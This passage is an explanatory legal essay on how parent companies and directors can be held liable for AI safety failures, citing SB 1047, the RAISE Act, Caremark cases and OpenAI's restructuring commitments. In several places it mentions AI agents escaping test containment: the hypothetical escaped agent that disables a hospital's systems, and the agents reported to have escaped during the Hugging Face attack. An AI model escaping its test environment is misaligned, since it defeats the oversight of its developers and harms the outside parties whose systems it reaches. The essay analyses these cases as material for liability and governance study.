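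In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court allowed villagers to sue the English parent of a Zambian copper mine in England over pollution from the mine. The court did not decide whether the parent, Vedanta, was liable, but it said that a parent may owe outsiders a duty if its published materials claim that it supervises its subsidiaries, even if it does not. An AI group that publishes a safety framework in the parent's name might create such a duty.

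### California's vetoed clause

California's legislature tried to write a broader rule for AI into the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which it passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the following month. The bill would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and impose joint and several liability on affiliated entities, so that the state could collect the whole sum from any of them. A court had to reach two conclusions first:

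- In developing the group's corporate structure, the affiliated entities "took steps to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".
- As a result of those steps, the structure of the developer or its affiliates would frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or injunctive relief.

Both conditions were necessary, and the court could go only as far as other law allowed. In a summary of the bill at the time, the law firm Pillsbury (2024) overstated the court's duty, writing that courts "shall" impose the liability and leaving out both conditions. Acheson, Chou and Epstein understated it in *California Passes Leading AI Safety Bill, Awaits Governor Approval*, writing that courts "may" impose the liability, which would have made it discretionary.

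The clause would have worked well against the new sister company. If the parent created an empty company after the researchers had warned it about the test, and moved the model there to keep the developer's $5 billion out of reach, a court could easily find a deliberate and unreasonable attempt to avoid liability. The clause is harder to apply to the developer itself. If the parent set up the developer years ago to hire staff and keep separate accounts, the structure wasn't designed to avoid paying victims, and the parent would owe nothing however large the damage.

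The word "unreasonably" would have caused the most argument. People form companies partly to limit their liability, as the law allows, and a judge would have had to decide when an ordinary use of that right becomes unreasonable, with no guidance from the bill. The definitions reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, do not say what an affiliated entity is either. A cloud company with a large minority stake in a developer could not have been sure whether it was one. But the bill defined a developer as a person that trained a model, and a "person" could be a group of persons acting in concert. The attorney general might have argued that a parent and subsidiary that trained a model together were jointly the developer, without using the affiliate clause.

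The second condition would also have limited the clause to large claims. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and later violations up to 30%. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the first penalty could be $100 million. The example developer could pay that, so its structure would frustrate recovery only if its assets were impossible to seize. But the bill set no maximum for damages, so they could exceed what the developer could pay.

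The same part of the bill voided contracts that made customers take over a developer's liability in exchange for access to its products. A parent company's guarantee would probably have remained valid, because it adds another party who can pay without releasing the developer.

The clause was in the bill from early on, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) summarizes it for an April hearing. The Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 by June, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed it in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Opponents mostly attacked the bill's liability as a whole. The California Chamber of Commerce, whose letter the Assembly committee quotes, called the requirements vague and impractical and complained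 that developers would be liable for failing to foresee misuse by others. It argued that the penalties made AI business in the state too risky. That objection is stronger for a parent than for a developer, since the parent may have had no part in the decision. But the clause applied only to parents that had arranged the group so as to avoid liability, not to those that had merely invested.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whatever they were used for. He did not base his objection on any of the points above.

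### New York's version

An early draft of New York's RAISE Act copied the affiliate provision in California's SB 1047 almost word for word, including both conditions. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the bill, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in March 2025, and MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes it as inspired by SB 1047. Critics again focused on liability in general. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* compared the bill to blaming a car manufacturer for every accident on the road.

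The clause was no longer in the bill when the legislature passed it in June, but a rule for transfers remained. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, the recipient became the responsible developer. The rule worked like a successor clause that nobody had to sign, so the new sister company could not have claimed that the law didn't bind it. But the rule could also have helped the group by moving responsibility to a sister company that might have no money. If the old developer kept any right, such as a license to use the model, the rule did not apply and the old developer stayed responsible.

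The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals that text and replaces it. Like SB 53, it uses affiliates' revenue to decide which developers are large enough to regulate. It defines a frontier developer as whoever trained the model or began to, and does not mention recipients. A large developer would instead have to file a statement with a state office and renew it whenever ownership of the model changes. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. The attorney general would at least know who these owners are, which would help in a lawsuit that relies on another law.

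### The whole group as one undertaking

European competition law, by contrast, applies to "undertakings", economic units that may each consist of several companies. If one of those companies joins a cartel, the European Commission can fine its parent too.

The leading case is *Akzo Nobel v Commission*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2009. Subsidiaries of the Dutch chemicals group had fixed prices for choline chloride, an additive in animal feed, and the European Commission had fined the parent and several subsidiaries €20.99 million jointly. The parent argued that the subsidiaries ran their own business. The Court held that when a parent owns all of a subsidiary's shares, the Commission may presume the parent has a decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct. The Commission does not have to prove that the parent took part in the cartel or knew about it. A parent can rebut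 this presumption by proving that the subsidiary acted independently, but parents have rarely managed to.

In *Sumal* (2021), the EU Court of Justice allowed a victim of a truck cartel to sue a subsidiary for its parent's infringement if the subsidiary's business had a specific connection with the cartel. Victims can therefore seek damages from such a subsidiary as well as from its parent.

If a safety law borrowed this rule, the example group would struggle to avoid it. A regulator would only have to show that the parent owns all the shares. The parent would then have to prove that a developer which depends on it for chips and cash makes its own decisions. A presumption based on full ownership is less useful against a founder or cloud provider with a minority stake, because the regulator would have to prove their influence. A parent that had given the developer a truly independent safety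 board would have the best chance of rebutting the presumption, so its good governance could leave victims with less money to claim.

### Why a turnover-based fine does not bind the parent

The EU's AI Act also uses large companies' turnover, but for the narrower purpose of capping fines. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so only if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, or obstructed the Commission, for example by refusing to hand over documents or give access to the model.

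The maximum fine depends on whose turnover counts. If the example developer has €2 billion in annual turnover and the whole group has €40 billion, the maximum is €60 million based on the developer's turnover and €1.2 billion based on the group's. The Act's article on general-purpose models refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention undertakings, so a company could contest the larger figure. But in *ILVA* (2025), the Court of Justice based the maximum for similar fines under EU data-protection law on the turnover of the whole undertaking.

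The parent would not automatically owe even the larger fine, because turnover only affects how much the Commission can charge. The provider owes the fine, and a provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. A parent that sells the model under its own brand may therefore be a provider itself. If the developer sells it instead, the parent loses money because its subsidiary is worth less. The parent may decide to pay the fine to keep the business going, or it could let the developer fail. Any fine paid goes to the public purse, and victims receive none of it.

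### Building liability orders

England and Wales have a rule that comes closer to what accident victims need. The aftermath of the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017, showed how hard it was to make anybody pay for dangerous flats. Property developers commonly set up a separate company for each project and wound it up once they had sold the flats.

Under section 130 of the Building Safety Act 2022, the High Court can make an associated company liable for certain building defects, including those that endanger people through fire or structural failure, if it considers this "just and equitable". The court can do this without proof that the associate did anything wrong or that the group set up its structure to avoid liability. Companies are associates if one controls the other or the same body controls both. This need only have been true at some time between the start of the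 building work and the order, so the group cannot escape liability by selling the company later. The court can also make an order after the original company has dissolved.

The High Court made the first such order in December 2024, in *381 Southwark Park Road RTM Company v Click St Andrews*. A developer took the roof off a London block of flats to build on top of it, and rain poured into the homes below. The work also left structural and fire-safety defects. The developer was in liquidation by the time of the order, and the judge made its parent, Click Group Holdings, liable as well. A year later the court made orders against associates of Ardmore Construction, a contractor in administration. One of those orders covered liabilities not yet established in court.

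Because the test covers the whole period, moving the model to a new sister company would achieve nothing under an AI version of the Act. But that version would need to attach liability to something other than a building. A block of flats stays at one address, but developers copy, retrain and distill models, and several companies may hold some version of the same one. Liability tied to a particular training run or incident would probably be easier to define. "Just and equitable" is also vague, which helps a court deal with an unforeseen trick but makes it harder for a lender to work out what the parent might owe.

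### Should limited liability protect a parent at all?

There are good reasons to keep the debts of companies in a group separate. A parent can start a new business without risking its other assets, and a bank can lend to one company without studying the rest. If any subsidiary could bankrupt the whole group, the parent's lenders would have to monitor all of them, and its pensioners and suppliers could lose money over a business they had nothing to do with. Group liability also falls hardest on developers with rich parents. A parent might respond by selling its developer to owners with less money, which would leave victims worse off.

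But some of the standard arguments for limited liability do not apply within a corporate group. One is that it lets ordinary people buy shares without risking their homes. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who defended limited liability in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985), pointed out that making a parent company pay does not expose any person to unlimited liability. Whether the parent's own shareholders should also pay is a separate question.

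The victims' strongest reply is that they never agreed to the arrangement. A bank that lends to the developer can read its accounts, charge more interest or demand a guarantee from the parent. A hospital whose computers the escaped model shuts down can do none of this. If the damage comes to $20 billion, the victims bear $15 billion of it even if they collect all $5 billion the developer owns, while the parent keeps any profits the developer has already paid it.

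A legislature could address both arguments by making affiliates liable to accident victims and public authorities, but not to lenders and others who could have negotiated. The bank would still get only the protection it bargained for. It might charge the parent more for its next loan, because the developer's victims could now compete for the parent's assets. That higher price would give the parent another reason to ask who had approved the test.

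## What can directors be sued for when safety oversight fails?

Directors who let a dangerous test go ahead may have breached a duty to their own company, even if they owed no duty to the people whose systems the test damaged. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the usual claim is that the directors breached their duty of oversight. Lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after the 1996 case in which a judge first described the duty.

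### From Caremark to McDonald's

Caremark International, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million over accusations that it illegally paid doctors for referrals. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this, and the two sides settled. When Chancellor William Allen approved the settlement in 1996, he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that legal problems are reported to them. He also called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) said that description was still accurate.

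In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors breach their oversight duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Either way, a shareholder has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The Court treated this as disloyalty. That helps shareholders, because an exculpation clause does not protect disloyal directors, but it also means that even gross negligence does not breach the duty.

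In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Court revived a lawsuit against the board of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had spread listeria and killed three people. Chief Justice Strine (2019) relied heavily on omissions from the board's minutes. The 2014 minutes mentioned none of the ten positive listeria tests that Blue Bell received that year. The board had no food-safety committee, set aside no regular time for the subject and did not require managers to report on it. Blue Bell pointed out that it was subject to food-safety regulations and plant inspections, but this did not show that the directors themselves were monitoring food safety. An AI developer could make the same mistake by filing every report that California requires while its directors never discuss containment.

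Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for aircraft safety, rarely discussed the subject and failed to respond properly to the first crash. In 2021, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, let the oversight claims against the directors continue but dismissed those against the officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

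In a January 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the same court held that officers owe an oversight duty too. King & Spalding's *Delaware Chancery Court Holds Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight* calls this the first such holding. An officer's duty mainly covers their own area of responsibility, so the example developer's head of research would have to watch for containment failures and report serious ones to their superiors, but would not have to monitor the company's taxes.

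The McDonald's officer still escaped liability. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must either ask the board to sue or show that most directors could not decide the question impartially. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the court dismissed the lawsuit in March. The judge found no viable claim against the directors, so they could decide impartially whether McDonald's should sue its former officer.

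### Boeing's second lawsuit

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Shareholders sued again, but this time the board had a record of paying attention to safety. To settle the first lawsuit, Boeing had created an Aerospace Safety Committee, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. In August, Zurn (2026), who had also decided the 2021 case, dismissed the new claims in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

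The shareholders listed 95 pages of warnings the directors had received about inexperienced workers, defective parts, poor records and much else. Zurn accepted Boeing's reply that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." In her view, a warning counts only if it reaches the directors and points to lawbreaking or a specific disaster so clearly that ignoring it implies bad faith. It must also concern much the same problem that later harmed the company.

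The reports on "stamping", or certifying that a manufacturing step is complete, show how much this standard allows. Managers told the board that employees were still certifying steps incorrectly and that two years of corrective work had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn read the reports as showing that managers were working on a continuing problem, which did not require the board to step in. A court might say the same of a quarterly report telling an AI developer's board that agents keep trying to leave their test environment and listing the fixes under way.

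In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Boeing's lawyers Nelles, Traps and colleagues conclude that detailed records help directors defend themselves. They have an interest in that reading, but the court's opinion supports it. The ruling gives directors a good reason to ask for safety reports, because a board that receives none looks like Blue Bell's, but it gives them much less reason to act on the reports. The first lawsuit clearly changed what Boeing's directors heard about, but it did not prevent the next accident, after which the Federal Aviation Administration identified 97 alleged failures to comply with its rules.

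Zurn also rejected the argument that the board acted in bad faith by approving ambitious production targets. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) treats this as reassuring for companies that set such targets after assessing the risks. An AI board that approved a tight release date could make the same defense, particularly if it had sometimes postponed a release for safety reasons, as Boeing had sometimes slowed production.

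Some claims still survive. In February 2026, Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) reported that a case against directors and officers of eXp World Holdings could continue because they had allegedly ignored clear signs of sexual misconduct. Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026) describes a 2025 case against the directors of a pharmaceutical company that had no way to bring regulators' warning letters to them, even as violations accumulated for five years. By contrast, the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that suffered a major hack, won dismissal in 2022. Two board committees had discussed cybersecurity but never reported to the full board, and the court did not consider this bad faith.

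### Who pays, and who receives the money

The first Boeing lawsuit settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. That was about a tenth of the more than $2.2 billion in penalties and compensation that Boeing had to pay under its agreement with federal prosecutors over the crashes.

The lawsuit over privacy at Meta, Facebook's parent company, went further than any earlier Caremark case, reaching trial in July 2025. Shareholders had first sued seven years earlier over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The defendants, who included Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, denied wrongdoing and settled on the second day of the trial, before he had to testify.

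Meta received $190 million in the settlement, all of it paid by directors' and officers' insurance. The shareholders had sought $8 billion, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*. Insurance Journal (2025) puts the claim at $7 billion and the recovery at 3%. The shareholders' lawyers planned to request up to 30% of the settlement plus $4.8 million in expenses, which could leave Meta with about $128 million. Meta had paid the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a $5 billion fine.

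The $190 million went to Meta, and none of it went to Facebook's users. Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025) explains that the shareholders who sued did not receive the money directly because their suit was derivative. In a derivative suit, shareholders enforce a right that belongs to the company, and the company collects any damages.

The oversight duty does little for outsiders, mainly because only shareholders can sue over it and any money recovered goes to the company. Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream killed three people, but the shareholder who sued its directors did so because the recall had left the company short of cash and forced it to accept an investment that diluted the existing shares. If he won, the money would go to Blue Bell. If an escaped AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could not bring an oversight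 claim unless it owned shares in the developer. The developer's shareholders may not want to sue, since a risky early release might have made them richer.

In the example group, the developer's only shareholder is its parent. A shareholder of the parent could ask a court for permission to sue on the developer's behalf, or could sue the parent's own directors for failing to monitor the developer. Blue Bell had a similar structure. The shareholder sued on behalf of a holding company that made no ice cream itself, and the courts treated it and the operating business as one for the purposes of the complaint. But Blue Bell sold a single product, so safety was obviously central to it. The directors of a group with many other businesses could more easily argue that containment was a matter for the developer's board.

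### When broken safety rules count as disloyalty

Zurn distinguishes business risk from legal risk. Directors may accept a great deal of business risk in pursuit of profit, but they may not let the company knowingly break the law. The judge in the SolarWinds case observed that no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk.

The rule against knowingly breaking the law applies even when breaking it is profitable. Shareholders of Massey Energy, a coal company, alleged that its chief executive flouted mine-safety laws to cut costs. In that case, the Court of Chancery wrote in 2011 that nobody can be loyal to a Delaware company by "knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law". If the example group made $1 billion from an early release and paid a $1 million penalty under SB 53, its directors could not defend a knowing violation by pointing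 to the net gain. The profit might still reduce what they owed, because a court would have to decide how much the violation had harmed the company.

A safety statute can therefore make directors answerable without mentioning them. The duties Fontenot and colleagues list under the Californian law include reporting critical safety incidents and sending the state's Office of Emergency Services a risk assessment every three months. A board that never checks whether the company does these things is ignoring a legal risk. The directors' potential liability is much larger than the statutory penalty, because the company could also claim from them what it lost through lawsuits and departing customers.

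Breaking a voluntary framework doesn't have the same effect by itself. Suppose the example developer has promised in its framework to wait for the expert, and its directors knowingly let the test start early. If no law requires the developer to keep the promise, the directors have changed their minds about a business risk. A shareholder can use the framework as evidence that they understood the danger, but still has to prove bad faith. Zurn mentions warnings that a company is "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", which leaves some room for claims where no law was broken, but she also quotes a decision that says the risks must be legal violations.

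The same decision carries more legal risk for the directors if the developer is misleading customers about the check, or if SB 53 makes the developer's framework binding. The directors would then be knowingly allowing the company to break the law, unless they had lawfully weakened the framework first.

A settlement or court order can have the same effect as a statute. Facebook had agreed with regulators in 2012 to get users' permission before sharing their data, so the shareholders could accuse its directors of tolerating violations of a legal obligation, not just a privacy policy. If California wins an injunction that requires OpenAI to stop escaped agents automatically, OpenAI's directors will have to monitor the company's compliance, even if no statute mentions automatic shutdowns.

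### What a shareholder would have to plead

Suppose a pension fund owns shares in the example group's parent, whose board has nine members. An agent has escaped from a test at the developer, a regulator has fined the developer $1 billion, and the fund wants to sue the parent's directors. Three warnings came before the escape:

- In January, engineers told the developer's head of research that an agent had briefly reached an outside server. The head of research told nobody.
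- In March, the parent's board received a report that rated containment a "moderate" risk and listed the repairs under way.
- In May, the parent's head of security sent all nine directors a paper for their meeting about the release date. It said that the test would start on Monday, before the expert had finished, and that this would be illegal. The minutes record a decision to keep the release date and do not mention the warning.

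The January warning is useful against the head of research but probably not against the directors, who never saw it. To use it against them, the fund would have to show that the board had no system for learning about escapes, and the March report suggests that it had one. The March report is also weak evidence of bad faith, since it resembles the reports that protected Boeing's directors.

The fund's best evidence is the May paper. It reached the directors, identified an imminent violation and concerned the same test from which the agent escaped. A complaint could say:

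> On May 12, each director received a paper stating that the test would begin before the expert gave approval and that this would break the law. The directors discussed the release date that day and did nothing to delay the test. The agent escaped during that test, and the resulting fine cost the group $1 billion.

The fund must also explain why it did not ask the board to sue. The court considers each director and each claim separately, so the fund needs five of the nine directors to face a substantial likelihood of liability or to lack independence for some other reason. It could fall one director short, as Blue Bell's shareholder did at trial level. The trial judge found only seven of the eight directors needed, but the Supreme Court found that another might be biased because he owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign to name a university building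 after him. In the example, every director received the May paper, but one who missed the meeting and did not open the paper might still count as impartial.

These suits depend on shareholders getting the documents before they file. A shareholder can demand to inspect a Delaware company's books and records, as Boeing's shareholders did. In March 2025, Delaware narrowed that right to a list of mostly formal records, such as minutes and the materials given to directors for their decisions. A shareholder can normally get emails only if the company lacks some of the formal records or the shareholder proves a compelling need for more.

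The fund could therefore still get the March report and the May paper, but it might never learn about the January warning, which exists only in the engineers' messages. The amendments make claims against officers especially hard, because much of what officers know never reaches the board. They hinder a claim like the one against Blue Bell less, because the evidence for it is minutes that never mention safety.

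The same amendments made it easier for companies to protect deals with controlling shareholders from legal challenge. They also strengthened the presumption that a listed company's independent directors have no conflict of interest in a transaction. If courts apply that presumption to decisions about whether to sue, the fund may find it harder to show that a fifth director isn't impartial.

### Lawsuits against the boards of AI developers

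As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Shareholders have started to bring such claims, though mostly over copyright and in federal court. In April, a shareholder sued Adobe's chief executive and 13 other current and former officers and directors, claiming that the company's share price had fallen by more than 25% after authors and others began suing it for copyright infringement. The D&O Diary (2026) reports this lawsuit and a similar one in July against Microsoft's directors and officers.

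The Alphabet case is closer to the most advanced AI, since Alphabet's subsidiary Google develops the Gemini models. In November, a shareholder accused the board of ignoring red flags that Alphabet was misleading the public and unlawfully training models on creative works, images and recordings of people's voices. The complaint refers to a resulting "tidal wave of litigation" (Eslinger, 2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*).

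These complaints are about the use of data, not agents that escape from tests. Shareholders can probably sue over copyright more easily because infringement is illegal and its costs are already visible in other lawsuits, while a near miss in containment may break no law and cost the company nothing.

Shareholders can also sue over AI without relying on the oversight duty. In June 2024, several Tesla shareholders filed a lawsuit accusing Elon Musk of moving employees and chips from Tesla to xAI, and Tesla's board of letting him do it, according to Quartz's *Tesla shareholders just sued Elon Musk for 'brazen disloyalty'*. The lawsuit concerned who should profit from the AI work, and the plaintiffs would presumably have welcomed faster AI development at Tesla.

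*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. A board that ignored the requirement would break the law, which would help shareholders who sued. But a committee that met regularly and accepted whatever managers told it could also protect the directors, as Boeing's committee did.

### What public benefit status adds

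OpenAI's main company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in the charter and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. But the Delaware Code expressly provides that directors owe the affected people no duty on account of those interests, so those people cannot sue the directors merely for ignoring them.

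Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can enforce the balancing requirement. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. As things stand, only the example developer's parent could sue. If the developer were instead an independent public benefit corporation worth $5 billion, its shareholders would need a combined stake of $100 million to sue while it was private, but only $2 million after it listed.

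Even shareholders who hold enough shares to sue would find it hard to win. Directors meet the requirement if they make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless the decision is so poor that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Unless the charter provides otherwise, getting the balance wrong does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for a director without a conflict, so an exculpation clause can protect that director from damages. A court could still order the board to reconsider.

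Public benefit status is more useful as protection for a cautious board. If the directors delay a profitable model because it might endanger people, and an investor sues them over the lost revenue, they can reply that the law required them to consider those people. The status permits directors to put safety first, but a board that prefers speed can usually justify that too. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can also remove the status by changing the charter.

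### Leaving Delaware

A company can change much of the law that applies to its directors' duties by moving its legal home, without moving its offices. Some companies have left Delaware or considered leaving since a Delaware judge voided Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, a decision the state's Supreme Court later reversed. Tesla's shareholders voted in June 2024 to move the company's legal home to Texas.

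In Nevada, directors and officers are not personally liable for damages unless their breach of duty involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. The fund's claim over the May paper might survive there, because the directors had read that the test would be illegal. A claim like the one against Blue Bell would be much harder to make, since a board that never asks about safety may not know of any violation.

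Texas changed its law in May 2025 to protect the directors of listed companies in a similar way and to let those companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of the shares, for bringing a derivative suit. If the example parent's shares were worth $55 billion and it adopted the maximum, the pension fund would need $1.65 billion in shares, alone or with others. The chief executive, who holds $400 million, would also need other shareholders to join the suit.

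Moving to Nevada after an accident is less likely to protect directors. In a 2025 case about Tripadvisor's planned move there, the Delaware Supreme Court let the directors and the controlling shareholder proceed without proving that the move was fair to other shareholders, partly because they weren't trying to avoid any existing or threatened claim. If a developer moved in the week after one of its AI agents escaped, its directors would have trouble showing that they weren't trying to avoid such a claim.

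## Can a company's governance make directors answer for safety to outsiders?

Outsiders cannot sue over the oversight duty because directors owe it to their own company. But a company can give an outsider a role in its governance through its charter, its shares or an agreement with the state. The outsider may then be able to choose directors, block a decision or see what is happening inside the company.

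One of these powers may be of little use without the others. Suppose an independent trust elects five of the example developer's nine directors. It can replace them after an agent escapes, but if it hears about tests only from the chief executive, it won't know which tests to worry about. A regulator might read every safety report but have no power to stop a test. An expert with a veto may hesitate to use it if the parent company decides whether to renew the expert's contract.

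### What OpenAI promised two states

In 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of its profit-making business. Under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it instead left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in charge of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The Foundation received about 26% of the new company's equity, but its control comes from special shares called Class N stock, which give it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the power to remove them.

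The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's terms. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments she obtained in return. The two sets of terms overlap heavily on OpenAI's internal structure but differ in what they give the attorneys general.

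| | California's memorandum | Delaware's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Form | An agreement between the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit | A decision not to object, on condition that OpenAI made certain commitments |
| Regular meetings | Twice a year with Foundation directors, every quarter with senior members of OpenAI Group | None among the announced commitments |
| Advance notice | 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for OpenAI Group, materially weaker rights for the Class N shares or a headquarters outside California | Notice of significant changes in corporate governance, with no period announced |
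| Who can enforce it | The attorney general, in San Francisco Superior Court | The attorney general, who represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries |

Both states required OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance the two. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the two agreements and considers this one the most important.

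The rule removes profit as a reason for taking a risk, but directors could still have other reasons to hurry. A director could sincerely believe that humanity will benefit if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors, and approve an early test because of that belief. It would be difficult to prove that a director who gave this explanation was really thinking about the share price.

### What the safety committee can stop

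The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend all of its board meetings. He also receives all the information its directors regularly receive.

Neither power would have helped much against the attack on Hugging Face. The agents escaped during testing, before there was any release to halt. Kolter's access to the directors' papers couldn't have warned him of an attack that OpenAI says it learned about only from Hugging Face.

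The committee may have broader powers over testing. California's memorandum lets it oversee model development as well as deployment, and entitles it to "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions relating to safety and security. A separate contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group must set out that right, and OpenAI must give the attorney general a copy. The wording of that contract will therefore largely determine whether a risky test needs the committee's approval.

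A committee of the Foundation may also be less independent of OpenAI Group than it seems. The agreements require only two Foundation directors, one of them Kolter, to stay off OpenAI Group's board, and they gave OpenAI a year to arrange that. The others can serve on both, so if the Foundation's board wanted to overrule OpenAI Group's, most of its members might also sit on the board they were overruling. The memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duty to the mission, but OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

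### Who can enforce the promises, and whether anyone has

California's memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Many of the promises concern what OpenAI Group will do. The Group is not a party, but the Foundation controls it and can make it comply. No director signed personally, and the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. The attorney general could ask the court to order the Foundation to keep its promises, and the memorandum can't end without his office's written consent.

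A reserved power is hard to enforce against the people who hold it. OpenAI promised that the committee would have the authority to halt a release, so it keeps that promise even if the committee never halts one. The Foundation's control has a similar weakness because it lasts only while the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and the Foundation's own board decides whether to give them up. The 21 days' notice gives Bonta time to go to court before a change of control, but not the power to veto it.

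The Foundation's directors face more personal legal risk than the memorandum alone suggests. The memorandum acknowledges that they owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit's public beneficiaries. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", and Jennings represents them. She could sue Foundation directors who betrayed the mission, which comes closer to making directors answer to outsiders than anything in ordinary company law. But she would have to show that they breached their duty, and directors who made a bad judgment in good faith would have a strong defense.

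Neither attorney general appears to have invoked the agreements since the attack in July 2026. California's lawsuit relies on other laws, not on a breach of the memorandum. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported in November that Jennings's office in Delaware had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. A subpoena demands information and doesn't accuse the company of breaking a commitment.

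The memorandum might still help Bonta in his dispute with OpenAI over information. It requires OpenAI to give his office timely information about its operations before their regular meetings. If OpenAI was as unforthcoming before those meetings as the California Department of Justice says it was in response to subpoenas, Bonta could argue that it also broke the memorandum.

Campaigners cannot compel Bonta to act. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition calls on him to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and to examine whether the Foundation is keeping its commitments. Intervening after a listing would do more harm, because a court order changing OpenAI's structure could then hurt many ordinary shareholders.

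### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board has used its formal power against the company's management once, with poor results. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave few details.

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman. The nonprofit controlled the business, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the directors resigned. The employees also had money at stake, since a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees'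 letter. Within five days, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

The directors could choose the chief executive, but they couldn't keep the staff or the computing power that gave the company its value. They also had trouble finding out what the company was doing. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

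In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the critic Weissman calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the profit-making company. Altman's dismissal in 2023 was arguably an attempt to do so, though its failure supports Weissman's conclusion. The failure is weaker evidence that outsiders could not stop a dangerous test. A law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. Dismissing a popular chief executive without a clear explanation is also much more drastic than delaying one model. Employees who would leave over Altman might accept a six-week delay, especially if the committee published its reasons.

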